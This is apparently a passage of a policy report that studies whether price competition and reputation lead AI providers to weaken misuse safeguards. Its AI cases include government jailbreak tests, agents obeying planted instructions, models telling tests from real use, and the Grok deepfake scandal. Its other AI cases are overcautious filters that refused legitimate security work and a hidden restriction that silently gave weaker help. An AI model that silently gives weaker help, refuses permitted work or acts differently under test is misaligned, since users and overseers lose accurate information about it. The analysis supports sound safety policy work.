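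In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents trade for 16 rounds. The AI sellers soon cut their prices, and by about the fourth round most AI customers were buying. The table compares these markets with the human markets from 2011. All of them had competition but no rules and no reputation.

| Players | Customers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Average price paid | Customers per active seller |
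|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 73% | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 77% | 99.8% | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1, sellers told to maximise their own payoff | 67% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1, sellers told to care only about fairness | 100% | 2% | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1, sellers told to maximise the total payoff | 100% | 6% | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The AI customers mostly looked for a low price and ignored the seller's incentive to cheat. They bought heavily from the cheapest seller and kept buying after bad treatment, so dishonest sellers had no reason to change. Reputation raised total income when the sellers had no stated goal but lowered it when they were selfish.

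One sentence of instructions cut undertreatment from 100% to 2%, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the sellers. Newer models may also behave differently. The sellers who maximised the total payoff lost money on average, which no real company could do for long. How the AI customers behaved is probably more relevant to misuse safeguards. If businesses let software agents choose their AI provider, and those agents look mainly at price, providers will gain even less from quality that does not appear on the price list.

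### English hospitals with free and fixed prices

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried hospital competition twice, under different price rules. From 1991, hospitals competed for contracts from public agencies that bought care for local patients, and negotiated prices with them. The government promoted this competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it.

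Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, used these policy changes to estimate how competition affected patients. They counted the other hospitals within 30 minutes' drive of each hospital and tracked the share of heart attack patients who died. Their data covered 1991 to 1999, so they could compare the same areas with and without competition. More competition was associated with more deaths and shorter waiting times. According to Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, the decline in care more than cancelled out a 7% gain from better technology.

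The buyers could easily see waiting times but had little information about the quality of care. Hospitals under pressure seem to have sacrificed quality to shorten waiting times, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work predicts.

The second attempt came in 2006, when patients got a choice of five hospitals and hospitals moved from bargained prices to regulated ones (NBER, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*). *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) studied 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year, and compared how results changed after the reform in areas with more and less room for competition. Competition improved a quality that patients find hard to judge. Where there was more room for competition, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

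A commentary from the Health Foundation disputes the size of this benefit. It objects that the research relied on routine hospital records and assumed that these identify heart attacks reliably and allow a fair adjustment for how ill patients were. It concludes that the benefit was marginal at best. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the evidence from both periods for a medical journal and questioned whether it justified extending competition further. Besides the price rule, the two periods differed in who chose the hospital. Public agencies chose it in the 1990s, and patients had more say after 2006.

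Still, the price rule should matter for a simple reason. In a made-up example, a hospital treats 100 patients and could improve its care for £50 per patient.

| Change in the hospital's profit | Margin of £500 per patient | Margin of £100 per patient |
|---|---|---|
| The improvement attracts 20 more patients | +£4,000 | −£4,000 |
| The improvement attracts nobody | −£5,000 | −£5,000 |

When the price is fixed and leaves a good margin, a hospital can profit from any improvement that brings in enough patients. Price competition shrinks the margin, so the same improvement loses money. Price competition seems to have had the same effect on reputation in the experiment by Mimra and colleagues.

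The bottom row applies to most misuse safeguards. An improvement that attracts no buyers loses money at either margin, so protecting AI providers' margins would not give them a commercial reason to invest in it.

Buyers of hospital care in the 1990s, like buyers of AI services, compared prices and could hardly see quality. But bad care, unlike a missing weapons filter, harms the customers themselves, so patients or their doctors would act on better information about quality.

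### Garages that repair cars and garages that test them

Competition seems to make garages more honest. Rasch and Waibel used undercover visits by the German automobile association and found that garages with more competitors within 10 kilometres were significantly less likely to cheat. The survey by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also covers a Swiss study in which Gottschalk and colleagues sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. Of these, 28% recommended treatment anyway, and the number of other dentists nearby made no difference. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call the overall effect of competition on fraud in credence goods markets "at best ambiguous".

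A driver whose brakes are failing wants to know about it, but one whose exhaust is too dirty mostly wants to pass the emissions test, because the pollution harms other people and failing means paying for repairs. A garage can therefore please its customer by passing a car that should fail.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Something other than leniency, such as newer cars in areas with many garages, could explain the higher pass rates, but the lost customers suggest why a garage would be lenient.

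Other research supports the suspicion that inspectors adjust results. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that the number of recorded results drops abruptly at the legal limit. As soon as the state's tighter standards took effect, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* argues that competition is especially likely to encourage illegal services when sellers are not free to compete on price. A garage that cannot lower its fee can still attract customers by being lenient, and it earns more from each one when the fee is high. If leniency brings in 20 extra customers, the garage gains $200 at a margin of $10 per test, but only $40 at a margin of $2. Limits on price competition can therefore improve care in hospitals but make emissions tests worse, because patients want good care and drivers want to pass.

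### Why emissions testing is the closest match

Of these markets, emissions testing has the most in common with misuse safeguards:

| | Misuse safeguards | Laboratory repairs | Hospitals | Emissions tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers if quality is low? | Mostly strangers | The customer | The patient | The public |
| What do customers notice? | Price, speed and refusals | Price, and whether the repair worked | Waiting times, and quality only with difficulty | Whether the car passed |
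| What do customers want? | Few refusals | A repair that works | Good care | A pass |
| Can sellers compete on price? | Yes | Yes | In the 1990s, but not after 2006 | Only to a limited extent |

The first and third rows matter most because in both markets the protection benefits people who have no say in the transaction, and the customer may prefer less of it. Emissions testing also has a weakest-link problem, because if a strict garage turns a driver away, the driver can go to a lenient one nearby.

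Several differences make the pressure on AI providers weaker than the pressure on inspection garages. Any driver with a dirty exhaust benefits from a lenient inspector, but most users of an AI model never run into a filter that blocks help with weapons, so hardly anyone would move to a competitor to avoid it. The comparison fits filters against hacking much better, as Hugging Face's experience suggests. Customers may also put up with some refusals to get a better model, whereas for most drivers one garage's certificate is as good as another's.

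Other differences make misuse safeguards more vulnerable. An emissions test produces a record, and the state can look for garages with suspiciously high pass rates. A provider that stops investigating suspicious accounts leaves no comparable trace. A garage also breaks the law when it passes a car that exceeds emissions limits, while an AI provider may be free to set its own standard. And an AI provider that drops a safeguard saves money as well as pleasing some customers.

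The emissions study is good evidence that competition for customers can weaken a safeguard meant to protect other people. It is weaker evidence about price competition, because the garages had limited freedom to set prices. The experiment by Mimra and colleagues and the hospital studies provide more direct evidence about prices, but the people harmed in them were customers or patients. No study found for this report examines harm to third parties in a market where sellers set prices freely.

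Less competition would not necessarily help either. Germany's three big carmakers stopped competing on the size of the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid in their diesel cars and coordinated to limit it. Smaller tanks left more room for luggage, which buyers value, but also increased nitrogen oxide pollution.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. An auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other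 people to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Duflo and colleagues also found that the plants responded to the new reports by polluting less.

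The market for audits had the same weakness as the market for emissions tests, because the paying customer wanted leniency and the neighbours breathed the pollution. But the experiment did not vary how many auditors competed or what they could charge. It stopped plants from choosing their auditors and made several other changes at the same time, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

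An AI developer that hires outside testers for its safeguards is in much the same position as the plants in Gujarat, and its testers also depend on being hired again. Their work would be harder to check than a pollution reading, which a second inspector can check by taking another sample from the chimney and comparing the two numbers. A second team could repeat the attacks on a filter, but there is no agreed measure of account monitoring that two teams could compare.

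## Reputation: when the fear of losing trust is enough

A provider that cuts a hidden safeguard saves money now but risks losing customers later. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that risk keeps a seller honest, assuming that no court enforces promises and that managers care only about money. They also assumed, heavily in reputation's favour, that as soon as a firm cheats one customer, every other customer hears about it and none trusts the firm again. Even so, firms in the model cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because a firm that only breaks even on good work loses no profit when its customers leave.

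Honesty is profitable only if the firm earns a quality premium, the margin above cost that it can charge because buyers trust its quality. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money". Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that it repays sellers for building a reputation, since a new firm has to sell good work cheaply until buyers trust it.

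### How large the premium has to be

Let s be the yearly saving from cutting a safeguard, p the yearly premium, r the interest rate, and d the yearly chance that buyers find out and leave for good.

1. Cutting the safeguard for one year brings in s.
2. If buyers find out and leave, the provider loses p in every later year. At an interest rate of 10%, $1 a year forever is worth $10 today, so in general the loss is worth p/r.
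3. The chance of this loss is d, so the expected loss is d × p/r.
4. Keeping the safeguard pays if d × p/r is at least s, which means that p must be at least rs/d.

Cheating for several years does not change the condition, because the provider faces the same choice each year. An earlier version of Shapiro's paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), reaches the same expression through a longer derivation. It names safety features as an example of qualities that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase.

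The table applies the formula to the two generations of Anthropic's weapons filter, with r = 0.1. Savings and premiums are expressed as multiples of the provider's computing cost.

| Saving from dropping the filter (s) | Premium needed if d = 0.5 | If d = 0.1 | If d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.237 (first version) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 (later version) | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If buyers have a 50% chance of finding out each year, a premium of 5% of computing cost is enough to protect even the expensive filter. If the chance is 1%, the provider would have to charge about 3.6 times its computing cost to protect that filter, before any other expense, while the cheap filter would need a premium of only 10%.

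Price competition removes the premium that gives providers a reason to be honest, but cheaper safeguards require a smaller premium. In the earlier price-war example, a million tokens sold for $0.11 and cost $0.10 to compute. The cheap filter leaves a premium of 0.09, which is enough if d is at least 1.1%. The expensive filter costs more than the whole margin, so the fear of losing customers could not make a provider keep it.

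Provider size matters more for investigators and red-teaming. At the old price of $2.60, the $2 million safety programme from the same example equals 31% of the small host's computing cost but only 0.15% of the large provider's. At d = 0.01, the small host would need a premium of 3.1, and the large provider would need one of 0.015.

The formula also assumes that the provider expects to stay in business. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium is enough if buyers know the date on which a firm will close, because the firm has no later sales to protect. An uncertain closing date is less damaging, but it still raises the premium needed. A host with a 40% chance each year of going under for unrelated reasons, for example, would need more than eight times the premium in the table, because its future premiums are worth so little. Expected growth lowers the premium needed, which helps providers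 that are gaining customers.

### Buyers who would have to defend the premium

In Klein and Leffler's model, competition does not eliminate the premium, because buyers know the lowest price at which honesty is more profitable than cheating. They know that anything cheaper must be bad and refuse to buy it, so a seller who goes below that price sells nothing.

The reputation argument depends on buyers wanting the quality in question. Buyers of model access have little reason to turn down a low price just because weak safeguards might put strangers at risk. But they pay more for better models, and a provider with a large margin on its best model has a lot to lose if a misuse scandal drives customers away, so the margin can incidentally protect safeguards. However, customers who leave also give up the better model. A lead in capability therefore raises the margin but makes customers less likely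 to leave, and its overall effect on safeguards is unclear.

We can treat d as the chance that buyers find out multiplied by the share of them who then leave. If there is a 50% chance that buyers find out but only one in fifty then leaves, the expected loss is the same as at d = 0.01. Better detection can raise only the chance that buyers find out, not the share who leave.

Much of the penalty for low quality normally comes from dissatisfied customers who leave. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that high-quality firms have more customers because fewer of them leave dissatisfied. With misuse safeguards, however, the dissatisfied customers are mostly those whose harmless requests the filter blocked, so the careful provider loses them.

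### Who finds weak safeguards

Government testers now publish some safety results that a private buyer could not afford to produce. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, a gap large enough to see without careful statistics.

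Later tests have covered safeguards less regularly. CAISI's published findings on Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 concentrate on what the models can do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined safeguards again. The model refused most requests for hacking help that stated a malicious purpose, even after testers tried 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and were not openly malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Z.ai, the developer, had published no safeguard results of its own.

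Testers can work fast. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, a few days before the planned release of the weights, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network.

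These tests cover some sellers much better than others. CAISI tested the safeguards on the public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, with the developers' filters switched on. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It did not query Z.ai's service or any other host, and it warned that safeguard results there might differ. This kind of test therefore cannot detect that a host has removed its filter.

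Testing before release has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now tell tests from real use more often than before. A model that behaves better during tests would make its developer's safeguards look stronger than they are.

Public ratings could turn such results into a score that buyers can read quickly, but only if results are available. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the model for 31 of them. Only nine of those 31 had the result available by launch day, so buyers could have compared safeguards at launch for about 1% of the models. The companies may have run other tests privately.

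Companies can also report on themselves. OpenAI's promise to announce any loosening of its safeguards in response to a competitor would raise d if the company kept it, but such a promise also depends on the company's reputation.

### Why incidents are a blunt instrument

Journalists and victims can expose a weak safeguard without access to the provider's systems. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. In a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. But anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so naming the model does not necessarily identify a company that could have stopped the attacker.

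Incidents also hit careful providers, because some misusers get past good safeguards and a popular model attracts more of them. If a careful provider has a yearly chance d₀ of a ruinous scandal and a careless one has d₁, the condition becomes

p ≥ s × (r + d₀)/(d₁ − d₀).

Buyers weaken the reward for being careful when they blame every provider for every incident. If scandals hit only careless providers, with a 50% chance each year, the cheap filter needs a premium of 0.002. If careful providers also face a 25% chance, the required premium rises sevenfold to 0.014. That is still small, but the same problem would be much more serious for an expensive safeguard.

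Counts of incidents by provider could help buyers tell the two apart. Begeek's *Grok : un moteur involontaire de la vague des deepfakes* (2026) reports that Resemble AI linked xAI's chatbot Grok to 87% of the AI-generated files in deepfake attacks it recorded in early 2026. Resemble AI sells deepfake detection, and a heavily publicised product may be easier to trace than others. Still, a share that large would be hard to explain by popularity alone.

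### Grok after the January scandal

In January 2026, a scandal broke over sexualised images that users had made with Grok from photographs of real people. Few failures of a misuse safeguard could be easier to notice, because the images circulated in public, the victims could recognise themselves, and headlines named the product. What happened next depended almost entirely on whether users cared enough to leave.

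Grok gained users in the quarter of the scandal. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026), about 89 million people a month used Grok features at the end of 2025 and about 117 million at the end of March, an increase of 31%. General growth explains only a small part of this increase. Grok and the social network X together had 520 million monthly users in December, according to Social Media Today, and 550 million in March, according to the June filing by SpaceX (2026), whose AI business includes Grok. The share of these users who used Grok features rose from about 17% to 21%.

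These are the company's own figures, from a document meant to attract investors, and nobody knows how fast Grok would have grown without the scandal. The publicity may have brought in new users. Most users also paid nothing, since X and xAI together had about 6.3 million paying subscribers. A bank that chose another provider would not show up in a count of monthly users.

Revenue for SpaceX's AI segment could easily hide a loss of Grok customers, because it has grown quickly from several sources. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, puts the segment's revenue at $818 million for the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it had reached $7.6 billion. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the rise to computing leases, the purchase of the coding company Cursor and reported deals with Anthropic and Google, as well as to Grok.

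Some users may have chosen Grok because its safeguards were loose. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Most adult content involves no victim, but a strict filter against undressing real people would probably block some of it by mistake. xAI would have to weigh those false refusals against the harm to strangers.

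xAI did promise to improve. In June, however, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform. The more serious threats to the company have come from outside its customer base. Several authorities opened investigations, and by November there were also lawsuits from people who say Grok made naked images from their childhood photographs, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*.

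### DeepSeek after the government's test

The DeepSeek case is harder to interpret. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but that growth came before the test, so it doesn't show how buyers reacted. A brief search found no later usage figure for DeepSeek alone.

Chinese open-weight models as a group kept spreading. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, described their popularity as growing a year after the test. The two House committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of Cursor. In November 2026 they found that American companies of all sizes were increasingly adopting the models because of their low prices, the freedom to adapt them, and performance close to that of the leading American systems. The committees were arguing for government action,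 so they had some reason to stress how far the models had spread, and they found much of the use hard to track.

DeepSeek may have lost customers to other Chinese developers during that year. If so, many of those customers probably moved to a better or cheaper model rather than one with stronger misuse safeguards, given what testers found in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

CAISI had even given buyers selfish reasons to avoid DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted, and one American model did similar work for 35% less. If businesses kept adopting Chinese models despite these warnings, a warning only about harm to strangers would presumably have deterred fewer of them.

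Buyers may have distrusted CAISI, though. Its announcement quoted the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so a company could reasonably read it as trade policy. A test by several governments, as with Kimi K3, is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

Open-weight models pose a further difficulty. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines pays DeepSeek nothing, so it can stop using the model but has no premium to withdraw.

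### Sellers with no name to lose

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know who made what they bought and that a disgraced firm cannot come back under a new name. Neither assumption holds at the bottom of the market for model access. Unidentified individuals ran most of the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied, and several of those services soon vanished. Such a seller can collect payments, attract complaints, close the website and open another. Shapiro calls this the "fly-by-night" strategy.

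Small hosts are usually real companies, but they may still have little reputation to lose. When a marketplace such as OpenRouter sends each request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest, the customer may never learn the host's name. People who use a product built on an open-weight model may not know which model it is either, because companies can adapt and rename these models before building them into products.

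Money that a firm cannot recover if it closes also gives it a reason to behave well. Klein and Leffler's examples include luxurious shopfronts, advertising and specialised machines. A developer that has spent years building a brand and training models has a lot of this money at stake. A host that rents its graphics processors by the month has hardly any, because it can hand them back.

Large companies can put the reputation of their other products at stake. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2012) shows that a firm with a monopoly on one product can use that product's reputation to vouch for another, and so credibly offer quality more cheaply than specialised competitors. A cloud company that dominates some other market might run safeguards on open-weight models for this reason. This works only if customers would hold a misuse scandal against the company's other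 products, and the Grok figures give little reason to expect that they would.

### When one provider's scandal hurts the others

Klein and Leffler also consider buyers who cannot tell sellers apart. One seller's bad work then reduces sales across the whole industry, and the seller responsible bears only part of the loss. Suppose customers regard 24 hosts as interchangeable and learn that one of them has no filter, but not which one, so they mark all 24 down by a twenty-fourth. Each host now needs 24 times the premium to stay honest. For the cheap filter at d = 0.5, the required premium rises from 0.002 to about 0.05, half of the 10% margin in the price-war example. At d = 0.01 it is 2.4, which no host in a price war could earn.

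Shared blame does give the larger companies a motive to watch the smaller ones. The developer of an open-weight model is associated with every incident involving it, even when a careless host let the misuser in. Moonshot already checks whether hosts run its models accurately, because bad answers reflect on Moonshot, and it could check misuse filters for the same reason. The House committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer could require filters in these agreements, but that would make its model more expensive to host than a rival's.

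## Business buyers and procurement demands

The Grok scandal does not seem to have driven many individual users away, but a business that builds a product on a model can lose its own customers when the model fails. If a travel agency's chatbot gives wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency has to deal with the angry traveller and perhaps a regulator, so it has a reason to pay for a safer model. A business buyer such as a bank can also negotiate over what it gets, which an individual user cannot. Whether this pressure from buyers helps against misuse depends on which failures cost them money.

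### One developer and several competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to m competing firms. The model lowers the firms' production costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, and the firms bear the cost. More safety training makes accidents rarer. The game has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every firm.
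2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm adds training data until the total reaches

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | The amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model |
| β | How quickly accidents become rarer as data is added |
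| b | What preventable accidents cost the firm, per unit it sells, before any extra training |
| A | How much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one |
| λ | The price of one more piece of safety data (not the share of informed customers, as in the earlier model) |

The formula comes from comparing what one more piece of data saves the firm with what it costs. With k pieces, accidents cost the firm b/k^β per unit sold, which lowers its profit by A × b/k^β. One more piece saves about βbA/k^(1+β) and costs λ, so the firm adds data until the two are equal. The developer's training counts towards the total, so firms add less data when the developer has done more training.

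### Why the firms spend more than suits their industry

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The firm counts all of that business as a gain, although much of it is a loss to the other firms. Each firm therefore invests more in preventing accidents than would maximise the firms' combined profit.

This does not mean that more competition brings more safety. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with moderately similar products (γ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1. It uses 100 for the amount that each of two firms would choose.

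| Competing firms | Safety data each firm chooses | Amount that would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

When ten firms compete, each invests twice as much in preventing accidents as would be best for the industry as a whole, but a third less than each would if there were only two firms. Each of the ten sells less, so it gains less from preventing accidents.

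The developer may invest too little. Its training helps all the firms, but it bargains with each one separately and recovers only part of the gain in fees. Suppose it captures half of the gain, and its general-purpose data is worth only its square root to a firm (100 pieces count as 10). If it charges a subscription, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. If it charges per token, as the large developers do, the figure falls to 18% with five firms, because a fee on every token also reduces the firms' sales and they resist it harder. Together the firms would be willing to pay for more, but nobody negotiates for all of them. In this example they make up the shortfall with their own training, so the industry wastes money but accidents do not increase.

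Tsoy also considers price competition between developers. If firms can switch developers but find it costly, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, because a lower fee does not change how much a buyer values extra safety data. If switching is free, developers cut prices until they earn nothing, and they leave the market. Firms that move to an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training, because no developer is adding to it for them.

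This result is more hopeful than the two-provider model's, at least for developers whose customers are slow to leave. It depends on customers who lose money when safety fails.

### Harm that the buyer does not bear

In the formula, b covers only harm that the buying firm bears. With β = 1, investment rises with the square root of b, so halving b cuts investment by about 29%. A firm that bears 1% of the harm buys a tenth as much safety data as one that bears all of it. If b is zero, the firm buys none, and the developer does no extra training because nobody will pay a higher fee for it.

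For misuse, b depends on whose product the misuser uses. If the travel agency's own chatbot helps someone commit fraud, the agency may be embarrassed, so b is above zero. If the fraudster instead uses a separate account with the developer, the agency loses nothing. The agency therefore has a reason to pay for safeguards on its own chatbot, but almost none to pay for safeguards on other people's access to the developer's model.

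Several features of the model make it too optimistic about misuse. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks to focus on smaller, more frequent errors. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, so there are no false refusals to put buyers off. All safety investment in the model goes to training, but account monitoring and identity checks also need staff.

Making the developer liable does not necessarily help. If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer recovers the cost through higher fees and nobody invests more. New liability for harm that nobody paid for before raises investment, provided training can prevent most of that harm.

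### What a hundred large customers asked for

Some of the largest buyers do not want providers to store their conversations, as a dispute over data retention shows. Many companies had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider analyses each request and answer and then discards them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it began keeping all requests and answers for 30 days, even for customers with that arrangement.

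According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. An extortion campaign may also stand out only when the provider looks at many requests together. Without stored data, a provider can only check each request on its own.

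Customers, particularly in regulated industries, objected to Anthropic's enterprise data retention policy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says most regulated buyers wanted zero retention. Customers also had alternatives. The Stack reports that in August OpenAI introduced a policy similar to the one Anthropic later adopted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* dates Anthropic's policy change to September 1.

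Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists what they asked for.

| What customers wanted | Their reason | What Anthropic offered |
|---|---|---|
| To store the data themselves, under their own encryption keys | Adding a data vendor means notifying their own customers and changing contracts | Storage in the customer's account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft |
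| To have their own staff review suspicious activity | Rules restrict who may see, for example, privileged legal material | Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data |
| Monitoring that meets their regulators' standards | They already watch for misconduct by insiders | Control over how the data is reviewed |

All 17 organisations quoted in the announcement mention data protection or control over data, and none asks what Anthropic does about misuse by its other customers. Anthropic chose these quotations to advertise a data-control product, so large buyers may still raise the question elsewhere. The quotations do show what the buyers pushed for hard enough to make Anthropic redesign a safeguard.

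The customers did not object to monitoring itself. Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved business customers' stolen login details, and a bank wants to know if somebody is running attacks from its account. The same system looks for attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons, so the buyer's interest in protecting its account supports a safeguard that also protects people outside the business.

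Anthropic does not charge for the new system, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage and, as Help Net Security points out, now have to find staff to deal with the alerts. That moves part of the cost of investigating misuse from the provider to the customer. A bank's security team, for example, may well do the job better than an outsider who knows nothing about the bank.

The alert service could work less well for a software company with thousands of end users. If an alert concerns one of them, the company has to decide whether to cut off a paying user. A customer that was itself misusing the AI would receive the alerts about its own behaviour, although only eligible organisations can join the service and few fraud rings are likely to qualify.

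Anthropic announced the new system before it was ready and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime. For part of the autumn, it therefore gave up monitoring across sessions for some of its largest customers, after explaining in June why it needed that monitoring. By November 23, business customers could keep their requests and answers on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

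Contracts can also deal with misuse by placing duties on the buyer. Anthropic's data agreement for American schools keeps student data under the school's control and requires the school and its users to follow Anthropic's usage policy. Such a clause commits the school not to misuse the model but gives it no say in how Anthropic polices anyone else.

### Buying through a cloud company

Many businesses get their models from a large cloud company, which may add monitoring of its own. Google Cloud uses safety classifiers and other automated tools to look for abuse in logged requests and answers, for both its own models and Anthropic's. Google employees may read flagged requests and contact the customer. If the customer does not fix the problem, Google can suspend or close the account.

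Customers cannot always turn off logging for abuse monitoring. Google Cloud tells them that opting out may be impossible for some advanced AI features, and that their own encryption keys do not protect these logs. Default monitoring helps because buyers do not have to ask for it or pay for it separately, so even those who value misuse safeguards least get the same monitoring as everyone else.

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret can also impose its conditions on every cloud company that sells the model. Under the June policy, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to turn on data retention before they could use the new Claude models, so they could not avoid the rule by changing cloud providers. The developer of an open-weight model has less power to do this, because a host can download the weights and run the model without the monitoring.

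Hosts would not have to develop much new technology to add safeguards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of a running model. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology in its products. But the paper's favourable ratings hold only if the misuser is not too capable and the company running the model cooperates, which a host that competes on price needs some reason to do.

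Privacy concerns limit how closely hosts can check requests for misuse, even when they are willing to do so. Ansari notes that checking individual requests intrudes on users in a way that checking training runs does not. The banks raised a commercial version of this problem when they complained about stored conversations.

### Buyers who want fewer restrictions

Some professional buyers object to misuse safeguards. Hugging Face's investigators switched to an open-weight model after commercial filters refused their work, and other security specialists had similar problems with Fable 5. The newsletter *AI Waves 13* reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that the model refused anything remotely connected with hacking, even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche complained that the filter treated a request for secure code as security work.

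The filters scan everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can block a customer because of text the customer never typed. Anthropic admitted that it had made the filters too strict and promised fewer false refusals.

Buyers also objected to a restriction they could not see. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic had disclosed in Fable's technical documentation that the model would recognise requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. The research platform alphaXiv objected that a researcher who got a weakened answer could not tell whether the idea, the code or the provider was at fault. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

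In the statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false refusals. Buyers have good reasons to object to a hidden safeguard, but making it visible also makes it more expensive, and the buyers who demanded visibility did not want the safeguard in the first place.

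The most powerful buyer to demand fewer restrictions was the US government. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, demanded to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, objecting in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

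In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to hear the case again.

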